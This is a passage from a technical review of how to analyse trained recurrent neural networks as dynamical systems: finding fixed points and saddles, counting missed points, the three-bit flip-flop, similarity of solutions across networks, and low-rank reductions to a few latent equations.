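These numbers are not directly comparable because q depends on the network's size and time step. Since q adds up the squared velocities of all units, it is 100 times as large for 1,000 units as for 10 units moving at the same speed. If a discrete-time network is a continuous one simulated with step c, its state changes by c times the velocity per step, so q shrinks by a factor of c². With c = 0.01, a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ in discrete time is as strict as 10⁻⁶ in continuous time.

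A small q also does not guarantee that the fixed point is close. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the remaining distance is roughly the speed divided by |λ|. At a speed of 10⁻⁵, the distance is 10⁻⁵ if λ = −1 but 0.01 if λ = −0.001. The problem is therefore worst where the network is nearly marginal, with λ close to 0. Sussillo and Barak found two points with q around 10⁻²¹ in another of their networks. They acknowledged that these might not be true fixed points but called them fixed points because the difference had no practical effect.

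In *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, Katz and Reggia (2016) replace the arbitrary threshold with an estimate of the rounding error. For each unit, they calculate how large the computed velocity could be if the true velocity were zero, and they reject the point if any unit's computed velocity exceeds its bound. If the error estimate is right, a rejected point cannot be an exact fixed point, but passing the test does not prove that a fixed point exists nearby.

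Two points count as duplicates if no coordinate differs by more than 2⁻²¹ (about 5 × 10⁻⁷), and chains of such pairs merge into one point. Without a rule like this, repeated searches that end at the same saddle would inflate the count.

### Missed points

A search can miss a fixed point, and the values of q at the points it does find don't show whether this has happened. If a fraction p of the starting states leads to a given fixed point, n independent searches all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.5%, this is about 5% with 600 searches and 97% with six. For each rhythm, Yamaguti and Nakamura started from the average state and five slightly disturbed copies of it. All six searches led to the same point, which suggests that there are no other fixed points close to it but gives little information about the rest of the space.

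Starting from the network's own trajectories concentrates the search on regions that the network uses. This is usually sensible, but it can miss fixed points that lie elsewhere. In *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023) calculated the number and positions of the fixed points in a standard model of a chaotic network and found that the fixed points and the network's activity occupy separate shells of the state space. Trajectories of such a network may therefore be poor starting states for a search meant to find all its fixed points.

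Counting the fixed points by their number of unstable directions can reveal that a list is incomplete. In a continuous-time network with a leak and bounded units such as tanh, every state far from the origin moves inward. If no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, then by the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The pair of unconnected units passes this check because it has four attractors with no unstable directions, one repeller with two, and four saddles with one each.

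Sussillo and Barak's list of fixed points for their three-bit memory network fails the test. Of its 26 points, eight are attractors, two have four unstable directions and 16 have one. Ten points therefore have an even number of unstable directions and 16 have an odd number, so at least seven even points are missing. The missing points may be irrelevant to the task, since the search started from states on the task's trajectories. A list that passes the test can still be incomplete, because a search can miss one even and one odd point together.

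### Following a curve through the fixed points

Katz and Reggia's own search method does not depend on many separate starting states. They choose a direction c and look at all states where the velocity is parallel to it, so that

F(x) = αc

for some number α. With N units, this is N equations for N + 1 unknowns, the N activities and α. The solutions normally form a curve, which they call a *directional fibre*. Every fixed point satisfies the equation with α = 0, so every fixed point lies on the fibre, whatever the direction c. The algorithm moves along the curve in small steps and records a fixed point whenever α passes through zero.

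In the two-variable example with c = (1, 0), the velocity is parallel to c wherever dx₂/dt = 0, so the fibre is the line x₂ = x₁/2. On this line, α = x₁(1 − x₁²)/2, which is zero at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1. Following the whole line therefore finds all three fixed points, including the saddle.

Each step moves a short distance along the tangent, then uses a few Newton iterations to return to the curve. Katz and Reggia prove that, if the weight matrix is invertible, they can compute a step size for which these iterations always converge to the correct next point on the curve. With this step size, the traversal cannot jump to a different part of the fibre or reverse direction along it.

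This guarantee covers the piece of the curve that the algorithm is on, but a fibre can have several disconnected pieces. With c = (−1, 4), the fibre of the two-variable example is

x₂ = x₁/(2(4x₁² − 3))

The denominator is zero at x₁ = ±0.866, which splits the fibre into three separate curves with one fixed point on each. A traversal that starts at the origin goes off to infinity in both directions and never reaches the attractors. With c = (0, 1), the fibre consists of three straight lines that cross, and the traversal has no unique direction to follow at a crossing. The choice of c therefore matters, but a user normally cannot see the shape of the fibre in advance.

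Katz and Reggia compared the traversal with a local solver that, like the minimisation of q, can end at either fixed or slow points. In one network of 64 units, the traversal found 694 fixed points that the local solver missed, and the local solver found 476 that the traversal missed, so neither method was complete. In networks of 24 to 64 units, the traversal usually found more fixed points than the local solver. Katz and Reggia checked whether rounding errors explained this by recounting with all doubtful points in the local solver's favour, and the traversal still found more.

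### Solving piecewise-linear networks exactly

If the units have a piecewise-linear response, such as max(x, 0), we can replace the search with ordinary algebra. Consider a single unit in discrete time:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(z(t), 0) − 1

If z is positive, the update is 1.5z − 1, and its fixed point is z = 2. If z is negative, the update is 0.5z − 1, and its fixed point is z = −2. Each solution has the sign we assumed, so both are fixed points of the unit. The slope at z = 2 is 1.5, so that point is unstable. The slope at z = −2 is 0.5, so that point is an attractor. If we change the constant from −1 to +1, the solutions become z = −2 for the positive case and z = 2 for the negative case. Neither has the assumed sign, so this unit has no fixed point.

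With N units, we have to assume whether each unit is above or below its threshold, solve N linear equations, and check that the solution matches the assumptions. There are 2ᴺ combinations of assumptions, so 50 units require solving about 10¹⁵ systems of equations.

Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, avoid most of this work with an algorithm called SCYFI. It guesses a combination and solves the equations. If the solution contradicts the guess, the algorithm next tries the combination that matches the solution, and after a limited number of attempts it starts again at random. This takes many orders of magnitude less time than checking every combination, and the time often grows only linearly with network size.

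Eisenmann and colleagues call their results exact, and each point the algorithm returns is exact, because the algorithm solves linear equations and needs no tolerance for q. The list of points may still be incomplete, because the number of random restarts is limited, and they describe the algorithm as heuristic.

SCYFI can also find cycles, which the other searches in this section do not look for. Each point on a cycle of length k is a fixed point of k successive updates. For the earlier unit that alternates between +0.96 and −0.96, minimising q would find only the unstable fixed point at 0 and miss the cycle. That unit uses tanh, so SCYFI could not analyse it, but the same thing can happen in piecewise-linear networks. Eisenmann and colleagues applied SCYFI throughout training and found that sudden jumps in the training error coincided with bifurcations.

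*Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to find all the fixed points of a network whose connection matrix J has a low rank R. Without input, a fixed point satisfies x = Jφ(x), so it must lie in the R-dimensional space spanned by the columns of J. Most of the 2ᴺ combinations never occur in that space.

For rank 1, the space is a line. Each unit crosses its threshold at no more than one point of the line, so N units divide it into at most N + 1 intervals. Within each interval we know which units are above threshold, and we only have to solve one linear equation for one number. For rank 2, the thresholds are lines that divide a plane. In general, N thresholds divide an R-dimensional space into at most

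1 + N + (N choose 2) + … + (N choose R)

regions, and each region requires the solution of R equations. For a fixed rank, this number grows like Nᴿ instead of 2ᴺ:

| Rank R | Regions for N = 100 | Regions for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| 3 | 166,751 | about 167 million |
| N (no restriction) | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |

Checking every region finds every fixed point, and Pals and colleagues prove that this is always possible with the stated amount of computation. The method takes very little computation for ranks 1 and 2, but a network of 1,000 units already requires a considerable amount at rank 3. The response function must also be piecewise linear. For a tanh network, one would have to approximate the units with piecewise-linear ones or train a new network that uses them, and the guarantee would then apply to the approximate or new network rather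 than to the original.

Pals and colleagues used the method on networks they had fitted to the activity of other networks. In one test, the original network had to remember an angle and did so with fixed points arranged approximately in a ring. The method found all the fixed points of the fitted network, and they had the same arrangement.

### Training the network and its linear model together

Even with a complete list of fixed points, one must still choose which point to linearize around for a given state. A common choice is the nearest, but the nearest point may lie on the other side of a separatrix. Smith and colleagues also note that errors build up over many steps of the linear approximations. To test the standard method, they had to return to the network's true state after every step to keep the predicted trajectory from diverging.

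Their alternative trains three things at once: the recurrent network, a linear model that approximates it, and an *expansion network* that takes the current state and returns the point around which to linearise. The training objective rewards correct outputs from both the recurrent network and the linear model. It also contains two penalties:

- |e − F(e, u)|² for each expansion point e, so that these points become fixed or slow points of the recurrent network.
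- |a − h|², where a is the state of the linear model and h that of the recurrent network, so that the two stay close together.

After training, the expansion network gives a fixed or slow point for any state without a further search. In a memory task, the linear model ran through whole trials on its own and still had a much smaller error than the standard method had when predicting single steps.

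This does not help with an already trained network. The penalties change the weights and favour solutions that linear approximations describe well, so the co-trained network may solve the task differently from an ordinary one. The accuracy of the expansion points also depends on the training. Smith and colleagues checked them against fixed points from the usual numerical search, which is still needed as a test.

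### Searching for the separatrix directly

A saddle marks one point on the separatrix, the boundary between two basins, and its stable directions show how the separatrix runs nearby. Farther away the separatrix can curve, and its shape determines whether a given disturbance will switch the network from one memory to another. Dabholkar and Barak (2025) look for the whole separatrix in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*.

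A *Koopman eigenfunction* assigns a number ψ(x) to each state in such a way that this number changes exponentially as the system runs:

dψ/dt = λψ

If λ is positive, ψ grows and stays positive when it starts above zero, and stays negative when it starts below. ψ is zero along a trajectory only if it starts at zero, so no trajectory can cross between signs. The states with ψ = 0 therefore form the separatrix.

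For dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at ±1 and an unstable fixed point at 0, the function ψ = x/√(1 − x²) satisfies the condition exactly, with λ = 1, for states between the attractors. It is zero at the separatrix, x = 0, and its magnitude grows without limit as the state approaches either attractor.

Near the saddle of the two-variable example, we can calculate ψ from the Jacobian. For the eigenvalue 0.37, ψ is approximately x₁ + 0.73x₂. At the state (0.3, −0.2), ψ is about +0.15, so the state is on the same side of the boundary ψ = 0 as the attractor (1, ½), as we confirmed with the forward run. The smallest change that moves the state across this boundary has a length of about 0.12 and decreases both variables.

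No such formula is available for a high-dimensional network away from the saddle, so Dabholkar and Barak train a deep neural network to approximate ψ. Standard optimisation can then find states where ψ is zero and the smallest disturbance that would move the system into another basin. They propose using these predictions in experiments that stimulate neurons with light. Because the learned ψ is an approximation, the predicted boundary needs to be tested. This is easy in a model, where one can start the network on either side of the boundary and see where it ends up.

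## A trained network that stores three bits

The standard demonstration of fixed-point analysis on a trained network is the *three-bit flip-flop*. Sussillo and Barak trained a network to remember three bits, specifying only what its outputs should be. They then searched for its fixed points and found an attractor for each of the eight possible memories.

### The task and the network

The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero most of the time, but at random moments it delivers a short pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to match the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs. If the outputs are (+1, −1, −1) and a pulse of −1 arrives on input 1, they should change to (−1, −1, −1) and stay there. If the pulse is +1 instead, the outputs should not change.

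Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 tanh units with random connections J. Three output units compute z = Wφ(x), and a fixed matrix W_FB feeds these outputs back into the network. The training algorithm, called FORCE, adjusts only the output weights W. Because of the feedback, this also changes how the units drive each other:

dx/dt = −x + (J + W_FB W)φ(x) + Bu

W has three rows and W_FB has three columns, so training adjusts 3,000 numbers and adds a matrix of rank 3 to J. The random connections in J itself do not change.

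### Twenty-six fixed points

After training, Sussillo and Barak drove the network through all 24 possible single-bit changes, three from each memory. They picked 600 states at random from these trajectories and minimised q starting from each, with the input at zero. The searches ended at 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each memory. Two repel in four directions and seem to connect groups of three memories, "with no obvious utility". The other 16 are saddles with a single repelling direction.

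We can compare this with three of the earlier unconnected units with self-connection 2, which together store three bits and have 27 fixed points:

| Repelling directions | Three unconnected units | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | none found |
| 3 | 1 | none found |
| 4 | none | 2 |

The totals are close only by accident. In the unconnected units, the memories are the corners of a cube, with one saddle at the middle of each of its 12 edges. The trained network has 16 of these saddles. If they all lie between memories that differ in one bit, at least four must lie between pairs that already have a saddle, and Sussillo and Barak did see more than one saddle between the same two memories.

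The parity count in the previous section showed that at least seven points are missing from the list. One of them is probably the state in which all activities are zero. With no input, this state is a fixed point because tanh(0) = 0. The search probably missed it because it lies at the centre of the cube, while the one-bit changes run between neighbouring corners.

### How a saddle divides two memories

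A saddle with one repelling direction attracts along the other 999, so the separatrix through it is a 999-dimensional surface. Near the saddle, this surface divides the 1,000-dimensional space in two, as a line divides a plane, with one memory on each side.

If the state starts at a small distance d from the surface, this distance grows as d·exp(λt), where λ is the positive eigenvalue. Halving d therefore keeps the state near the saddle for an extra (ln 2)/λ units of time. A pulse that only just switches the memory should take the longest to do so.

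Sussillo and Barak tested the role of a saddle in the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1). They raised the pulse on input 1 in small steps from 0 to its normal size of 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectories came closer to the saddle, until the state crossed over and settled in the new memory. To show these trajectories, they had to plot the state along the input direction, because pulses push the state out of the space spanned by the three principal components that contain most of the network's activity.

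Part of this result was inevitable. As the pulse size increases, the state at the end of the pulse moves continuously from one basin to another. Some pulse size must therefore leave the state exactly on a boundary, from which it can reach neither memory and will normally flow to an unstable fixed point. The test also showed that the search had already found this point. However, the test covered only one of the 24 transitions, and a full-size pulse carries the state past the boundary without necessarily bringing it near the saddle.

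### Designed memories and discovered ones

The designer of a Hopfield network chooses its memories in advance. In the flip-flop network, the task directly determines only the number of memories, because eight different outputs have to persist without input. Training determined the 1,000 activities that make up each memory, and the task would also have allowed the network to hold the memories as cycles with a constant output instead of fixed points. The weights are not symmetric, so no energy function guaranteed that the network would settle.

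The two designs also combine patterns differently. At a memory of the flip-flop network, the feedback into the units is the sum of the three columns of W_FB, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its bit. Such sums are the memories of this network, whereas in a Hopfield network that stores three patterns they are the three-way mixtures, which count as spurious states.

Hopfield networks can have "redundant" saddles, although Sussillo and Barak remark that networks designed to store eight patterns have none. Their remark may be true of the 1986 design by Hopfield and Tank that they cite. Take a large, untrained Hopfield network that stores three random patterns at gain 2. The equal mixture of patterns 1 and 2, at (κ₁, κ₂, κ₃) = (0.96, 0.96, 0), repels towards these two patterns and also along κ₃, with an eigenvalue of +0.08. Solving the equations on either side of it gives two further saddles,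 at about (0.88, 0.88, 0.72) and (0.88, 0.88, −0.72). Each has one repelling direction, which leads to pattern 1 on one side and to pattern 2 on the other, so these two memories have two saddles between them.

Spurious attractors matter more than surplus saddles, because a network that settles in one gives a wrong answer. Sussillo and Barak found none in their network, but they searched only from trajectories where it performed its task correctly.

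### A graph of memories and pulses

Training can create spurious attractors too. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) found some in a network trained on the two-bit version of the task and used them to explain its errors. Their networks have 500 units and run in discrete time. As in the three-bit network, training changes only the output weights, and the output feeds back into the units.

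They summarise a trained network as a graph, with an attractor at each node and an arrow wherever an input could move the network from one attractor to another. To construct it, they:

1. Find the attractors by minimising q.
2. Record how pulses displace the state when the network is near a given attractor. In their 500-unit networks, three dimensions were enough to describe these displacements.
3. Place a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 starting states around the attractor in these three dimensions, run the network from each without input, and note where it ends.
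4. Draw an arrow from attractor A to attractor B if any start around A ends at B. The distance from A to the nearest such start estimates how far a pulse has to push the state.

Each arrow also has a weight, which is the share of the escaping starts that end at B divided by the distance in step 4. If half of them end at B and the nearest is 2 units away, the weight is 0.25. A large weight means the switch is easy, whether or not the task requires it.

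In a network that performed well, the arrows that change both bits at once needed a much larger displacement than those that change one. The task requires this because each pulse should change at most one bit. The attractors lay almost exactly in a plane, but the pulses pushed the state out of it. A plot of only the two leading principal components would therefore have shown the memories but not how the network switches between them.

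Another network had a low average error, of order 10⁻³, but occasionally gave a visibly wrong output. At about step 13,200 of a test, for example, its output was near (−0.84, −0.40) instead of (−1, −1). The graph contained two spurious attractors, which would not have been detectable from the average error. One of them produced this wrong output, and an arrow with a large weight led to it from the correct memory. The network still responded sensibly to later pulses, because the strongest arrows out of the spurious attractors led to correct memories.

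Ceni and colleagues also compared two networks with the same training error, about 10⁻⁴. One had two unwanted arrows and unevenly weighted wanted ones, and it broke down when the standard deviation of the noise reached 0.08. The other had no unwanted arrows and broke down at 0.14. This difference is consistent with the graphs, though two networks are too few to establish a rule.

### Do other networks find the same solution?

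A single trained network might have found an unusual solution, so Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on the three-bit flip-flop for *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four architectures (a plain recurrent network, the LSTM and two other gated designs) with two response functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations 30 times from different random starting weights.

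They compared the networks in two ways. First, they compared the geometry of the activity by measuring how well a linear transformation can align two networks' responses to the same inputs. Second, they built a graph of each network's fixed points. They started the network 100 times at a small distance from each fixed point and recorded where it went. The resulting probabilities are the weights of the graph's arrows. An attractor has an arrow only to itself, while an unstable point has arrows to the attractors around it. To compare two networks' graphs, they matched the fixed points by sorting them by the output each one produces, then computed the distance between the two tables of probabilities.

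The geometry differed systematically between architectures and between response functions, but the graphs were very similar throughout. A representative network had eight attractors, plus saddles with one, two or three repelling directions. These are the same kinds of point as in the three unconnected units. Maheswaranathan and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of fixed points is often universal, while the shape of the activity around them depends on the network's design.

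They also found that a trained network could be geometrically more similar to an untrained network than to a trained network with a different response function, on a separate task that required adding up a noisy input. Geometric similarity to brain recordings is therefore weak evidence that a model works like the brain.

The evidence for universality is incomplete, however, because it leaves out the networks most likely to have a different solution. The graph comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks whose number differed from the most common one, which were less than 10% of the total. They would probably have discarded Sussillo and Barak's 1,000-unit network, which has two fixed points that repel in four directions. It seems safe to say that trained networks usually store the three bits in eight attractors,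 though the saddles between them vary more.

### Tasks with several solutions

Other tasks give less uniform results. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, begin with a network of two tanh units that starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 such networks and describe three kinds of solution. In one, the network has an attractor near the target. In another, it circles on a loop that passes near the target. In the third, it passes through the target at the right moment and then decays to zero. All three solve the task, but only the first has a stable fixed point that holds the answer.

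They then trained 400 networks on each of three larger tasks. In one, *delayed discrimination*, the network receives two pulses separated by a delay and has to report which is larger, so it must remember the size of the first. Some networks held this size at approximate fixed points and others in cycles. Both kinds performed well on the delays and pulse sizes used in training. With longer delays and larger pulses, the output of a network that used cycles began to oscillate.

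In another task, the network had to reproduce the interval between two pulses. Because reproducing an interval depends on how the activity moves and not only on where it stops, Turner and colleagues built a different kind of graph. Each node is a region of the state space whose states give the same output and have the same possible pasts and futures under the task's inputs. Four types of graph accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. The architecture affected how common each type was, and one type that never appeared among the plain networks was the most common among networks of gated units.

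Turner and colleagues call their results "superficially opposite" to the universality finding. They attribute the difference partly to their tests with unfamiliar inputs and partly to the tasks. They conjecture that a task has one main solution if it requires an informative output at every moment, as the flip-flop does, and may have several if it requires one only at the end. They support this with a test of one of the tasks from the earlier work, in which the networks differed in degree but not in kind. The conjecture still needs a direct test, such as training networks on the same memory task with and without requiring continuous output.

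In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including flip-flops with different numbers of bits, to study what makes solutions more or less alike. To compare the dynamics of two networks, they fitted a linear model to each network's activity and measured how far apart the models were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They matched the units of the two networks as well as possible before comparing weights, because two networks can differ only in how their units are numbered. For behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied when a trial or its delay lasted twice as long as in training.

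| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| More change of internal features in training | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalties that favour low rank or few connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Adding bits to the flip-flop therefore makes the dynamics of separately trained networks more similar and their weights less similar, which is a good reason to compare networks by their dynamics. The result for larger networks holds when the amount of feature learning stays the same. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to change their internal features less, which can make their dynamics less alike. Huang and colleagues measured the average similarity of the activity and did not match individual fixed points, so two networks that score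 as similar could still have different saddles in regions they rarely visit.

When Yamaguti and Nakamura repeated training on a single task, the slowest of their four rhythms nearly always had a largely separate group of units. The overlap between the groups for the other three rhythms varied from run to run, and so did the mechanism of switching.

These studies compare the solutions that ordinary training finds. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to look for others by training networks one after another and penalising each new one if a linear model can predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. On a set of classic neuroscience-style tasks, the networks found this way held information in patterns of activity that kept changing, rather than in fixed-point attractors. Some outperformed the usual solutions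 under difficult conditions that were not part of their training.

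## Reducing a trained network to one or a few equations

A list of fixed points shows where a trained network's state can stop, but does not explain why the weights produce fixed points there. In a Hopfield network, the overlap equation explains this, because the connections can push the state only along the stored patterns. In some trained networks, the connections can likewise push the state along only a few directions, and other trained networks can be closely approximated by a network of this kind.

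### Networks of rank one

The simplest such network has a connection matrix made from two lists of N numbers, m and n:

J = mnᵀ/N, or Jᵢⱼ = mᵢnⱼ/N

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, study networks that combine a matrix of this kind with random connections. Leave the random part out for now. The units then receive from each other

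Jφ(x) = m × (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢφ(xᵢ)

The network combines the activity of all the units into a single number, using the entries of n as weights, and feeds this number back to each unit in proportion to that unit's entry in m. The connections therefore push the state only along m, whatever the state is.

Now add an input of constant strength u that reaches the units in the pattern I, and write the state as x = κm + vI + r. As in the Hopfield network, the remainder r decays to zero. The input part follows dv/dt = −v + u and settles at v = u. After these transients, one equation remains:

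dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢφ(κmᵢ + uIᵢ)

This reduction is exact for any m and n and any number of units. A Hopfield network that stores one pattern ξ has m = ξ and n = gξ. With tanh units and no input, the sum for this network is g tanh κ, as before.

If n is not proportional to m, the weights are not symmetric and Hopfield's energy argument does not apply. The network still cannot oscillate under a constant input, because a single variable governed by such an equation can only move towards a fixed point or away from one. If the units are bounded, the network always settles to a fixed point.

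### A memory in closed form

For some networks, we can solve the latent equation by hand. Suppose that the pairs (mᵢ, nᵢ) come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, that m has variance 1, and that the covariance of m and n, which is the average of mᵢnᵢ, is σ. Let the response function be φ(x) = erf(√π x/2), an S-shaped curve much like tanh, with slope 1 at zero and limits of ±1. For a large network without input:

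1. Split nᵢ into σmᵢ and a part that is independent of mᵢ. The independent part averages out, so the sum becomes σ times the average of mφ(κm).
2. For a Gaussian m with variance 1, integration by parts shows that this average equals κ times the average of φ′(κm). Statisticians call this Stein's lemma.
3. The slope is φ′(x) = exp(−πx²/4), and its average is 1/√(1 + πκ²/2).

The latent equation is therefore

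dκ/dt = −κ + σκ/√(1 + πκ²/2)

The factor 1/√(1 + πκ²/2) is the units' average gain. It is 1 when κ = 0 and falls as the units saturate. Apart from κ = 0, a fixed point needs σ times the gain to equal 1, which gives

κ = ±√(2(σ² − 1)/π)

For σ = 2, the two memories are at κ ≈ ±1.38. The slope of the right-hand side is −0.75 at both memories and +1 at κ = 0, so the memories are stable and the origin is unstable. If σ is below 1, the network stores no memory and its activity dies out.

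At a memory, unit i has activity κmᵢ, so the activities follow a bell curve centered on zero, whereas those in a Hopfield pattern take only two values. Many units have activity near zero, and one can't learn much about the memory from any single unit.

In an infinitely large network, the independent part of n has no effect on the equation, however large it is. If n = 2m plus independent values with a standard deviation of 4, for example, those values have no effect even though they account for 80% of the variance of the weights. In a network of 1,000 units they do not average out completely, and the effective σ would typically differ from 2 by about 0.15.

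### How an input turns memories on and off

An input can remove a memory without favouring either of its two states. Let the entries of I be Gaussian with variance 1 and unrelated to m and n. The input to a unit then has variance κ² + u² instead of κ², and the average gain falls to 1/√(1 + π(κ² + u²)/2). The condition that σ times the gain equals 1 now gives

κ² = 2(σ² − 1)/π − u²

With σ = 2, an input of strength 1 moves the memories from ±1.38 to ±0.95, and an input above 1.38 removes them. The connections do not change, but this stronger input pushes so many units into the flat parts of their response curves that feedback can no longer sustain the memories.

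This weakens the memory gradually. At u = 3, a small κ halves about every 1.4 units of time but never reaches zero, so in a network without noise the old memory grows back when the input stops. To erase the memory in a noisy network, the input has to last until κ is smaller than the noise.

An input can turn a memory on by lowering the gain of units that oppose it. Suppose that m and n have covariance 4 in half of the units and −2.4 in the other half. The average is 0.8, so the network has no memory. An input that reaches only the second half lowers the gain there. When the input strength u exceeds about 0.53, two memories appear, and at u = 1 they are at κ ≈ ±0.50. They disappear when the input ends.

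An input whose pattern is correlated with n contributes to κ as activity from the network does, which pushes κ in one direction. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic show that increasing such an input eventually removes one of the two stable states. If σ = 2 and the covariance between I and n is 1, the opposing memory disappears at u ≈ 0.40. The input acts like the constant cue in the Hopfield network, except that it also lowers the gain.

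Random connections also lower the gain, because they give each unit an extra input that is unrelated to m and whose variance grows with the strength of the connections. With random weights of standard deviation w/√N added to the example with σ = 2, the memories satisfy κ² = 1.91 − 0.54w², which puts them at κ = ±1.17 when w = 1. The activity becomes chaotic at w ≈ 1.63, where κ is still well away from zero. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe this regime in networks of tanh units, where individual units fluctuate irregularly but the average activity still lies along m and its sign still stores one bit.

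### Rank and the number of memories

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products, with lists m₁ to m_R and n₁ to n_R. The same derivation gives R equations:

dκᵣ/dt = −κᵣ + (1/N) Σᵢ nᵣᵢ φ(Σₛ κₛmₛᵢ)

Each additional pattern in a Hopfield network adds a pair of memories. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) shows that additional ranks do not each add a pair if all the units belong to one Gaussian population with mean zero, meaning that their entries in the lists all come from the same Gaussian distribution.

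In that case, the average gain G depends only on the length of the list κ = (κ₁, …, κ_R), and not on its direction:

dκ/dt = −κ + G S κ

Here S is the R × R matrix of covariances between the n's and the m's. An eigenvector of S with a real eigenvalue λ above 1 gives a pair of fixed points, at the length where G = 1/λ. A small displacement from either point towards another eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ′, changes at the rate −1 + λ′/λ, so it grows if λ′ is larger than λ.

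In a rank-2 network with eigenvalues 3 and 2, the fixed points for the eigenvalue 3 are at a distance of 2.26 from the origin, and displacements towards the other eigenvector decay at a rate of 0.33. The fixed points for the eigenvalue 2 are at a distance of 1.38, but they are saddles because displacements towards the stronger eigenvector grow at a rate of 0.5. At any rank, only the pair of fixed points with the largest eigenvalue is stable. In a Hopfield network, by contrast, a pattern with a lower gain remains an attractor as long as its gain exceeds a threshold.

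If the two eigenvalues are equal, the condition on G fixes the distance from the origin but not the direction, so the fixed points form a ring. Hopfield's storage rule produces this case when the patterns have Gaussian entries instead of ±1, so the rule cannot store two such patterns as separate memories. Complex eigenvalues a ± ib give a stable cycle if a is above 1 and larger than the real parts of all other eigenvalues. G settles at 1/a there, so the state rotates at b/a radians per unit of time.

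More memories require several populations with different statistics. Each population contributes to the feedback in proportion to its own gain, and the gains can fall at different values of κ. Beiran and colleagues give an example of rank 1 with two equally large populations:

| | Covariance of m and n | Variance of m |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | −10 | 1.98 |
| Population 2 | 4.5 | 0.02 |

Near κ = 0, the first population dominates and pushes κ back to zero, which makes the origin an attractor. As κ grows, the first population saturates early because its entries in m are large, and the second population's positive feedback dominates. For erf units, the equation gives attractors at 0 and about ±7.1, separated by unstable points at about ±2.7. The original example uses tanh units and has the same arrangement. More populations can add attractors along the same line.

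Symmetry can also give a network several memories. In a rank-2 network, Beiran and colleagues place the centres of six populations at the corners of a hexagon, and the network has six attractors in a ring with saddles between them. The Hopfield network is also symmetric. When it stores three patterns, each unit has one of eight combinations of signs, so the network consists of eight populations with no spread within them. This symmetry accounts for both its memories and its spurious three-way mixtures.

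With enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any system of R equations within a bounded region. The theorem does not give the number of populations needed, and adding more does not always make a simulated network more accurate. Beiran and colleagues designed rank-2 networks to imitate a well-known oscillator. Going from 15 populations to 35 improved the theoretical prediction but not the simulated networks, because each population still had only 2,000 units and so deviated from its intended statistics.

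The three-bit flip-flop network has eight attractors, although training added only a rank-3 matrix to its random connections. If the added weights came from a single Gaussian population and were unrelated to the random connections, the network could have had at most two attractors. The trained weights must therefore have more structure than a single Gaussian population, or be correlated with the random connections. Beiran and colleagues note that this kind of training typically produces such correlations, and that they widen the range of possible dynamics.

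### Fitting a low-rank network to an ordinary one

Most training methods change every weight, and the resulting matrix has full rank. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components ordered by size, so one could keep only the largest. However, a large component can have little effect on the activity, as with the irrelevant part of n.

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, instead train a second, low-rank network to reproduce the activity of the first. Training adjusts m, n and the input patterns to minimise the squared difference between the output of each unit in the new network and that of its counterpart in the original. They increase the rank until the fit stops improving.

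They first tested the method on networks of 512 units whose rank they knew. R² is the share of the variance in the activity that the fit reproduces:

| Task | Rank | R² | Correlation of all weights | Correlation of effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the sign of a noisy signal | 1 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Compare two stimuli across a delay | 2 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Judge one of two signals, depending on context | 1 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
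| Decide whether two stimuli match | 2 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The effective weights leave out the part of n that has no influence on the latent equations. For three of the tasks, the method recovered the effective weights almost perfectly, although the full weights were only moderately similar. A good fit to the activity does not guarantee good recovery, since the matching task had the best fit and the worst recovery of the effective weights.

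They then turned to networks trained without any limit on rank. For the context task, a fitted network of rank 1 was enough. Truncating the original matrix instead required rank 4 or 5 for comparable accuracy, and a much higher rank with other training settings. For the matching task, a fitted network of rank 2 was enough. The fitted networks also performed the tasks correctly when connected to the original readout, even though they were trained only on the activity, not on the correct answers.

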